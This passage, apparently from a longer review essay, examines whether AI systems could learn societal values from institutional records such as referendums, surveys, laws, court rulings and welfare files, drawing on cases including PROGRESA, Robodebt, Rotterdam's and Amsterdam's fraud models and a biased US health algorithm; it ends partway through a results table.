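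The referendum is better evidence of what the public wanted, though voters could only accept or reject the whole package. According to the 2023 draft, reasons other than income explained much more of the variation in support between places, and the proposition would have passed even if nobody had considered their own income. More recently, *California voters still support high-speed rail* (Nieves, 2025) also reported that 62% of 1,445 registered voters wanted the state to continue construction. Yet in the main version of the 2024 model, 99.5% of tracts lose money under the 2022 projections. Many Californians evidently want something from the railway besides higher incomes, but we can't tell what it is from where the stations are.

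### Asking Mexicans about PROGRESA

A survey can test more directly whether an institution's values represent the public's. In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 residents of Mexico which households should receive cash transfers and which effects of a transfer mattered most. The questions about households varied the amounts step by step to find the point where a respondent was indifferent between helping one household and another. The table compares the median answers with the welfare weights implied by PROGRESA's original poverty score and by the score that replaced it in 2003. The units are log points, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

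| Household characteristic | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Income, per log point | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.072 (−0.109 to −0.039) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Each additional member | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.086 (0.075 to 0.096) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
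| Each year of the head's age | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | −0.001 (−0.004 to 0.002) | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.005) |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.416 (−0.580 to −0.300) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) concludes that residents' values broadly match those of the original programme, except that residents favour indigenous households. This is a generous reading of the estimates. Those for income, household size and education have the same sign for residents as for the programme, but residents' answers on income and size are also consistent with no preference. On education, the 1999 score counted a gain to a household whose head had finished middle school about half as much as the same gain to another household, while the median resident would count it only 6% less. Income is the only characteristic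 for which the programme's and residents' confidence intervals overlap.

Residents and the programme also both gave consumption more weight than households do. Relative to consumption, residents put more weight on sick children and missed school days than the programme did, but the programme's weights on those outcomes are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had to rescale the survey's weights on outcomes to the average size of the programme's, so only the relative sizes of the survey's weights are informative.

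The narrow intervals for some of the residents' answers show that the median answer was estimated precisely, but Mexicans may still disagree widely with one another. The survey is also from 2023, so it can't establish what Mexicans wanted in 1999.

Whether the programme matches public values also depends on what one compares. Björkegren and colleagues calculated who would have received transfers under the residents' stated preferences. Average outcomes would have been close to those under the actual policy. Consumption would have been about 1.4% higher, and children would have missed slightly fewer school days and been sick slightly less often. But the priority given to indigenous households would have risen from 0.61 to 2.29 log points, or from about 1.8 to almost 10 times that of similar households. The two policies would therefore differ greatly for an indigenous family just below the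 cut-off.

The 2003 score is very close to the residents' median on indigenous status and income. Officials could have arrived at the same weights while trying to predict poverty more accurately, so the match isn't evidence that the government had listened to the public. A learner that relied on the match would have no reason to expect it to hold after the next revision of the formula.

### One set of values or many?

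If government decisions reflected a single set of public values, different parties and agencies should reveal similar weights. Dutch parties do, though perhaps for another reason. Before elections, they submit detailed tax and benefit plans to an official economic bureau. *Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (Bas Jacobs, Egbert Jongen and Floris Zoutman, 2017) applied the inverse-optimum method to these plans. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system.

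An election plan should be closer to a party's own wishes than a law is, because the party hasn't yet had to bargain with coalition partners. But the plan has to win votes, and there are many middle-income voters. The researchers think such political considerations are key to explaining the weights. The similarity to the existing system suggests another reason for caution, because if every party starts from the current tax code and changes a few rates, their plans will all carry over weights that no party chose. Agreement between the parties would then be evidence of a shared starting point more than of shared values.

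Spending to save lives suggests the opposite. If a government valued lives consistently and wanted to save as many as its money allowed, the last dollar spent on road safety would save as much life as the last dollar spent on clean air. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins, about 147 times the medical figure.

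In *A Review of the Record* (1986), the economist John Morrall had found a similar spread among 44 federal regulations, from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. Taken literally, these figures would mean that some regulators valued a life several hundred thousand times as highly as others did.

There are good reasons not to take these cost figures literally. Lisa Heinzerling's *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) showed that many of the most expensive rules on Morrall's list had never taken effect, and that his treatment of future deaths had made some rules look much costlier. If an agency rejected a rule as too expensive, that is evidence that it didn't place such a high value on life. Tengs and colleagues also included measures that nobody had adopted. Part of the remaining spread in costs may reflect public values, since people may care more about preventing a slow death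 from cancer, or a risk they didn't choose, than about the number of years saved.

But such concerns would have to be extraordinarily strong to explain the whole range. Agencies also work under different statutes and budgets, and no single official decides how to divide money between hospitals and factory inspections. A learner that pooled the agencies' decisions to estimate "the public's value of life" would get an average that may not match the values of the public or of any agency.

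### Elections, bargaining and unequal influence

The best argument for reading public values from democratic decisions is that politicians who ignore the public risk losing office. They also learn through consultation about objections they hadn't thought of. Bargaining can reveal how strongly people care, which a yes-or-no poll doesn't. For example, a farming district may give up a new road to keep its hospital. On this view, a policy that has survived several elections is better evidence than a survey, because people had time to learn what it does and a real chance to get rid of it.

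Evidence from the American states supports part of this argument. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with 39 policies across the states. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy agreed with the majority only about half the time. This could happen if, for example, states tended to adopt a policy only when support reached 65%. A learner could then correctly infer that support is higher in a state with the policy than in one without it, but would be wrong to infer that most people in the second state oppose it.

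Like the status quo, lobbying is an obstacle, because it can produce the same decisions as sincere concern for a group. Fajgelbaum and colleagues point to economic models in which industries offer politicians contributions in return for favourable policies. In these models, the politicians' choices are mathematically the same as those of a planner who gives those industries extra weight. Even an analyst who recovered the weights perfectly couldn't tell whether they came from voters, the politicians' convictions or the contributions.

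Influence may also depend on income. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90% of these proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

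The reply weakens the claim that the rich simply rule, but it doesn't show that decisions represent everyone. When the groups agree, a learner can predict what most people want without knowing who influenced the decision. But when they disagree, the decision shows at most whose view prevailed, so the learner needs other evidence, such as a survey, to find out what everyone else wanted.

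## Are laws and court rulings better evidence of shared values?

Statutes have to win a public vote and judges usually have to explain their rulings, whereas a caseworker can refuse a claim in one line. Some legal scholars therefore argue that AI systems should learn society's values from the law. Nay (2023) makes the strongest claim in *Law Informs Code*. He accepts that law partly reflects who held power in the past, but thinks that, "if properly parsed", it is the most legitimate source of societal values a computer could learn from. The alternatives he considers are surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers. None of these has an authoritative way to turn conflicting views into one answer, whereas a legislature does this whenever it passes a law.

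Nay also thinks that statutes track public opinion better than polls do. Polls rarely cover local or obscure matters, and their results depend heavily on wording. Legislators can lose their jobs if they misjudge the public, so they have reason to work out which polls to believe. On this view, a ban on using a phone while driving is evidence of how people weigh convenience against the risk of an accident. The weak point is the link between laws and opinion, since, as described in the previous section, American states' policies agree with the majority only about half the time.

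Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, base their case for using law more on how people make it. Citizens can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts then test the rules in real disputes, adding detail over time. By contrast, a company's employees write the principles that guide its chatbot, usually with little public input. The researchers propose three uses of law: as a set of rules for AI systems to follow, as a source of methods for interpreting instructions, and as a model for relationships such as the one between an assistant and a client.

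### Stating a norm and applying one

The refused disability claim in the first section shows how a law differs from a case file. The caseworker applied a requirement for a specialist's letter. Her entry in the case file is evidence that the requirement exists, but not of why it exists or whether anyone thinks it is fair. The regulation states the requirement publicly, so claimants' groups can object to it and campaign against it.

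Suppose the woman appeals, and a tribunal decides that a family doctor's letter is enough because the nearest specialist has a year-long waiting list. The judgment sets out a norm, the reason for it and the facts that made it matter. The office can appeal, and the legislature can change the law. If neither does so for twenty years, that is some evidence that the people with the power to change the norm tolerate it. People can also challenge an arrest or a refused award, but a challenge that doesn't produce a reasoned ruling settles only their own case.

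Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how later judges use such a ruling as both a rule and an example. Several rules may fit the same example. The tribunal's ruling could mean that family doctors' letters count when waiting lists are long, or that claimants needn't supply evidence they can't reasonably get. A claimant who has no payslips because her employer went bankrupt would lose under the narrow rule and win under the broad one. Where precedent supports both readings, the judge chooses by considerations such as justice or good policy, then gives reasons that guide later judges.

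A learner that reads those reasons gets much more information than one that sees only "claim allowed". But the judge's choice between the two rules drew on values that the earlier ruling didn't settle, and a learner needs those values too if it is to extend precedent as a judge does. Judges also write with an appeal court in mind, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to their decision.

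Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, thinks AI systems could use law as a "coach" and not only as an umpire that penalises bad behaviour. He suggests that inverse reinforcement learning might work better on judges than on the public, because judges' behaviour may reveal what is legal, while ordinary people often act badly and so don't reveal what is ethical. He also argues that lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics, noting that American appeals courts uphold over 90% of federal trial courts' decisions. That figure overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions, especially about facts. Even perfect predictions of judges' decisions might not reveal their values, because judges may be applying statutes they dislike.

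### Obeying the law and learning from it

A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit is using law as a rule and doesn't have to infer what people want. A learner that infers from the same limit how people trade safety against time is using law as data. The case for obeying a law depends on whether it is legitimate, while the case for inferring values from it depends on whether it matches what people want. A law can meet either condition without the other, as when a fairly elected parliament passes a law that most people dislike or a dictator passes a popular one.

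Most of the argument in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* supports having AI systems obey the law. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, because law covers only a small part of a community's values. No law forbids ignoring a lonely neighbour, but a learner shouldn't conclude that nobody minds. Nay, who wants AI systems to learn from law as well as obey it, concedes that public law is better at showing what they should avoid than which goals they should pursue.

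Boeglin looks for positive values in spending laws. An AI system might conclude from them that society generally values supporting people who can't work over supporting people who don't want to, and local sports teams over graffiti collectives. The second inference is doubtful. A team's owners can threaten to move to another city unless they get a subsidy, which a graffiti collective can't do, so the budget may reflect bargaining power more than what society values. Where the law gives no answer, Boeglin suggests, among other options, that an AI system defer to the ethical views of the person it works for. That is reasonable for an assistant, but it isn't a way to learn shared values.

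Even a clear prohibition needs interpretation. Boeglin draws on a distinction between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which officials use to apply them. In most American states, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% commits an offence. The conduct rule is roughly "don't drive drunk", and the figure gives courts a measurable test. A learner that treated 0.08% as a moral boundary would wrongly conclude that people approve of driving at 0.079%.

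### Which disputes reach a judge

Few grievances produce a court ruling. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Richard Miller and Austin Sarat, 1980) found in a survey of American households that 718 of every 1,000 grievances worth at least $1,000 led to a claim against the other side, and only 50 led to a court filing. *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers, 2009) estimated that about two thirds of civil cases in two federal districts settled. *The Vanishing Trial* (Marc Galanter, 2004) reported that trials ended only 1.8% of federal civil cases in 2002.

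The disputes that reach trial aren't a random sample of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a tenant claims $10,000 from a landlord, and a trial would cost each of them $2,000. If both think the tenant has a 95% chance of winning, she should accept anything above $7,500, and he should be willing to pay up to $11,500, so they can settle. But if she puts her chance at 75% and he puts it at 30%, she wants at least $5,500 and he will pay at most $5,000, so they go to court. Disagreements this large are most likely when the case is close.

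Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials whatever the law is. If a new statute favours tenants, landlords will settle the claims they now have no hope of winning, and a new set of close cases will go to trial. Tenants could be far better off without winning a larger share of trials. A learner that measured society's sympathy for tenants by how often they win at trial would miss the change.

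Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee later qualified this conclusion in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), showing that under plausible assumptions the selection is only partial, so a change in the law still moves the win rate in the expected direction. Selection is also less of a problem for a learner that reads judgments instead of counting wins, because close cases are the best evidence of where judges draw the line.

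But the parties can influence which cases judges decide. Galanter pointed out in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that an insurer with hundreds of similar claims can settle the ones it might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. An injured person with a single claim usually just wants the money. The resulting rulings may be well reasoned and still favour insurers, because the strongest claims against them were settled before a judge could rule. Nay acknowledges that legal data can be biased, and cites research on bias in the published opinions of US appeals courts.

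### Valid laws that were unjust

Legislatures have permitted slavery and imposed racial segregation by following their own procedures. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned AI system must refuse to comply with such laws. They leave harder cases open, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. They also warn that a system choosing which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as a possible check. Any such check is a second source of values, which the system would need in order to recognise that a law is unjust.

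Boeglin answers that people should reform flawed laws for everyone, and that the alternatives have worse problems of legitimacy. This is a strong reply to someone who wants AI systems to follow different rules from people. It is less helpful to a learner, which has to decide what a flawed law is evidence of before anyone reforms it. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, Boeglin concedes that law "too often fails to be truly representative" and adds that developers might reasonably decline to align their systems with some countries' laws. The developers' own values would then determine which laws count.

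Courts and legislatures can also disagree with each other and with the public. In 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*, the US Supreme Court struck down the bans on interracial marriage that 16 states still had. A year later, only 20% of Americans in a Gallup poll approved of marriages between Black and white people, though some of the others may have disapproved without wanting a ban. By 2021, 94% approved. The ruling was poor evidence of most Americans' attitudes at the time, but it matched what they came to believe. Whether a learner should have trusted the statutes, the ruling or the poll depends on whether it is meant to learn current attitudes or the values people would hold after further argument, and the law can't settle which of these it should learn.

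Nay considers it an advantage that law changes with the public, because a system that follows the law gets updates automatically. But the updates can be slow. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the law only in 2024, long after prosecutors had all but stopped using it. Kolt and colleagues raise a newer problem. If AI systems help draft statutes and decide cases, other systems that learn from those texts will partly be learning what an earlier system produced. The researchers propose limiting the role of AI in lawmaking and keeping consequential decisions with humans.

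### Written law and enforced law

Legislators usually expect officials to enforce a law only some of the time, and they write it accordingly. If they want littering to cost litterers $5 on average and expect the police to catch one in 100, they will set the fine at $500. A learner that treated the fine as a measure of the harm people see in a dropped wrapper would overestimate that harm by a factor of 100. If the police actually catch one in 1,000, the average cost is 50 cents, and the learner has to decide whether the legislators' plan or the police's priorities are better evidence of what people want.

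Kolt and colleagues accept that perfect compliance could be undesirable for the same reason. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would not speed in a medical emergency, when most people would want it to. They reply that lawyers already have methods for finding the purpose behind a rule, and that legislatures may need to amend laws written for people. They add that ambiguity affects any instructions in ordinary language, including the ones AI companies write, and that courts at least have precedents and accepted methods for resolving it. These are good replies for an AI system that has to act. For a system learning values from the law, they imply that it needs to know how people apply a law and when they excuse a breach, as well as the text.

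### Rules that matter little in themselves

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that enforcement shows which rules people care about. It distinguishes important rules, such as speed limits, where one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, where it doesn't. By this definition, keeping to the right on the road is important even though keeping to the left would work just as well, because one driver on the wrong side endangers the others.

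Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their main example from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, which shows that these customs are more than habits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that such rules aren't silly to the people who follow them. For the Awá, the rules are tied to masculinity and the world of spirits.

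The paper then models why a group might keep such rules. In each interaction, chance selects a rule, a possible victim and a bystander. A third person, the scofflaw, obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by signaling that they are punishers. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, and they can leave for good and receive 0. Ignoring the small loss from signaling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers.

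Silly rules let members learn about one another with less risk. Suppose a member starts with a vague belief equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so she estimates the share of punishers at 1.2/2, or 60%. If the first bystander she meets doesn't punish, her estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may leave. If she instead sees ten bystanders and six are punishers, her estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 60% but far more secure. In a group with only important rules, she risks a loss in any of those ten interactions where she is the victim. If nine rules in ten are silly, she can expect to face that risk in only one of the ten.

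The simulations used groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting:

| Share of punishers | Members' beliefs | Effect of more silly rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Confident and correct | Groups shrink and collapse more often, because the rules cost something and teach nothing |
| 60% | Vague | If showing one's type is cheap, more groups survive |
| 40% | Vague and too optimistic | If showing one's type is cheap, members leave a failing group sooner |

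In the second setting, about 75% of the groups in which nine rules in ten were silly survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on AI agents that learned only from experience. The agents gathered berries on a grid. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, and agents without any taboo never learned to avoid it. Groups did learn when agents earned a reward for punishing anyone who ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave them more practice at punishing, and they ate less poison as a result. But the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning, because needless punishment lowered that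 total.

Both studies show that silly rules can help a group, but they don't show that real groups keep them for this reason. The researchers supplied the rules in both studies, and customs about dress or food may also survive because they mark who belongs. Still, the model shows how enforcement records could mislead a learner. If nine in ten of the rules that people uphold are silly, a learner that weights rules by how often people uphold them will put 90% of the weight on rules whose violation directly harms nobody.

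Counting punishments would be no better. In the first model, scofflaws obey whenever the bystander would punish them, so punishments never happen. A rule that the whole group would enforce therefore leaves the same record as one that nobody has thought of breaking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that a learner would make if it didn't distinguish silly rules from important ones. It would expect dress codes to be as similar from place to place as rules against dangerous driving, although silly rules can vary for no reason. It would also treat every enforced rule as equally important to people. This does little harm while the learner can obey every rule, but when that becomes too difficult, it will neglect safety rules as readily as dress codes. To avoid this, it needs evidence from outside the enforcement records about who is worse off when someone breaks each rule. It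 can't ignore the silly rules either, since an AI system that made efficient arrows with bright feathers would offend the Awá.

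## What went wrong when welfare and health systems trusted their records?

Governments and hospitals already act on institutional records at a large scale. Some of their systems for predicting who owed money, who was committing fraud or who needed care have done serious harm. These systems weren't designed to learn anyone's values, so their failures don't prove that value learning would fail. But a value learner would also have to infer unrecorded facts about people from entries in their files. Investigators could eventually check the systems' predictions against payslips or blood tests. It is much harder to check what a person wants, so a value learner could make similar mistakes without anyone noticing.

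### A year's income divided by 26

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, which recipients reported themselves. The department took income totals from the tax office, usually for a whole year, and spread them evenly over the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income someone had reported, they had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the department decided they owed it money.

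Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then studies from January to June and earns nothing. While she studies, she receives a benefit. Under a simplified, invented set of rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. She correctly reports no income for her 13 fortnights of study and correctly receives A$6,500. Averaging gives her an income of

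26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

With that income, she would have been entitled to only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100 a fortnight

The scheme would therefore find an overpayment of 13 × 400 = A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

The tax office's figure is correct, but it can't show when she earned the money. If she had earned all of it while studying, she wouldn't have been entitled to any benefit and would owe the full A$6,500. The yearly total is consistent with any debt from zero to A$6,500, and averaging gives a single figure by assuming that she worked steadily. As Austaxpolicy points out, this assumption is especially poor for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

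The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, for more than A$14,000 (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

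Officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to the cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. Tribunals then rejected many debts calculated by averaging, but the scheme continued until November 2019. Those rulings were also institutional records, and they were better evidence about the debts than the department's own files. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

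In 2021 another federal judge approved a first settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later made documents public that led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, adds as much as A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the new claim was true. The Department of Social Services expected the first payments before the end of 2026. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies document the data and assumptions behind such programmes and let independent experts examine the rules of automated decisions.

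A learner that saw only the debt files would have drawn false conclusions about people. It might have taken a missing reply as an admission and a repayment as agreement that the debt was fair. But the government took some of the money directly from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, which means many of those 381,000 people made no choice that could reveal anything. The files would also have made dishonesty look common among people on benefits, but the Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary released by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT.

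### Mistakes recorded as fraud

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of defrauding this system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

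*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry in 2020, described how officials could demand a whole year's allowance back because of a small error, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Officials treated an incomplete file as a sign of fraud, when it showed only that something was missing. The size of the debt reflected their all-or-nothing reading of the law more than anything the parents had done. Journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents worked for years to expose this.

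The tax authority also used a machine-learning model to choose some of the parents it investigated. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using Dutch nationality as a factor. But Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that it remains unclear how large a role the model played. Officials could have ruined many of these families without the model, because the severe rule applied to any parent they investigated, regardless of how they chose whom to investigate.

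### Who had been investigated before

Rotterdam's fraud model shows the effect of selection more clearly, because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and accidentally disclosed its training data. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

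The model combined 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city trained it on past investigations, each labelled by whether investigators had found "fraud". The same label covered both deliberate cheating and accidental rule-breaking, such as misunderstanding a form.

The city had chosen some of those earlier cases at random, but others came from anonymous tips or from themed checks on particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Lighthouse Reports explains how this mixture can bias a model even if no investigator discriminates. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break a rule. The city investigates women mainly after tips, half of which are right, and men mainly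 through neighbourhood checks, which find a breach in 20% of cases. The files will then record breaches by about 50% of the women investigated and about 20% of the men, so a model trained on them will rate women as riskier.

The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. The model therefore had very little evidence about young people, yet it gave them higher scores, and age was by far the most important factor in the scores.

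The journalists tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time and leaving the rest of each person's data alone. When they changed everyone's language data to show poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. The journalists didn't have the fraud labels, so this doesn't establish that the model was wrong more often about people with poor Dutch. But it wasn't very accurate for anybody. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, checks on people the model chose would find one in about 32%, and about two thirds of the people it sent for investigation would have broken no rule.

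Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after internal checks found bias that the city couldn't remove. The 21% is the important number for a value learner because, without the random sample, nobody could have known from the files that the recorded fraud rate was more than twice the real one. Complaint records have a similar problem when an office asks some groups for complaints but waits for others to come forward, and such records rarely include a random sample.

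### Amsterdam's attempt to correct the data

Amsterdam knew about these risks when it started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate further. It used only 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which wanted the city to stop the project.

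The training data were 3,400 past investigations, so the old selection problem remained. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's trial of the first version on recent applications, which had no consequences for the applicants. The model flagged about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly, and about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, about 18 of them wrongly.

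Whether this is unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. The city wanted the same share of all applicants in each group to be wrongly flagged, and that share was higher for non-Dutch applicants (18% against 14%). But among flagged applicants, the flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants (40% against 33%). If the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, correcting one gap tends to widen the other. The city had to decide which gap mattered more, and it couldn't learn that from past investigations.

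To reduce the first gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases where investigators had found a problem and more to cases where they hadn't. It did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

In 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had hoped to open fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing them. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, reversing the first version's biases.

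Lighthouse Reports has a likely explanation for the extra flags. More than half the training cases needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population, so the model's threshold was probably too low. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18% of women, and each sex made up half the applicants, the margin of error on the difference would be slightly larger than the difference.

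The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project. Caseworkers went back to reviewing the applications, although the city's own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center that this was "a bit like no decision".

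Reweighting changed how much each past case counted but couldn't change what investigators had decided in those cases, and the city admitted that the investigators' labels were open to interpretation. Similarly, a value learner could reweight complaints so that every neighbourhood counts equally, but this wouldn't reveal what people who never complained would have said. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. These people are missing from the training data, and the experiments with benefit letters in Pennsylvania and California suggest that many of them would take the money.

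### Sweden, Denmark and France

Other European agencies have been less open about similar systems. Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to look for fraud among parents claiming benefits to care for sick children. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024), an investigation by Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, found that the system wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners more often than others. The agency wouldn't disclose how its system worked, so the journalists relied on 2017 data held by an official inspectorate.

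Denmark pays extra pension and childcare benefits to single people, and its authorities have used an algorithm called Really Single to predict who secretly has a partner. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports in an account of Amnesty International's research that one of the algorithm's inputs is an "unusual" or "atypical" living pattern. The housing register shows who shares an address but not why, so a widow who moves in with her brother-in-law to save on rent may look the same as a woman hiding a relationship. A learner that relied on the register to infer how people want to live would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

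France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. By June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes. All three countries are in the European Union, whose AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk and will require their registration. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

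### Spending in place of need

A proxy can mislead even when the records cover everyone and contain no errors. Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm at a large hospital, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

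The algorithm didn't use race, and its predictions of spending were accurate for both Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including transport, work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the reasons, spending depended on access to care as well as need, so accurate predictions of spending understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

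To measure the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

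| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
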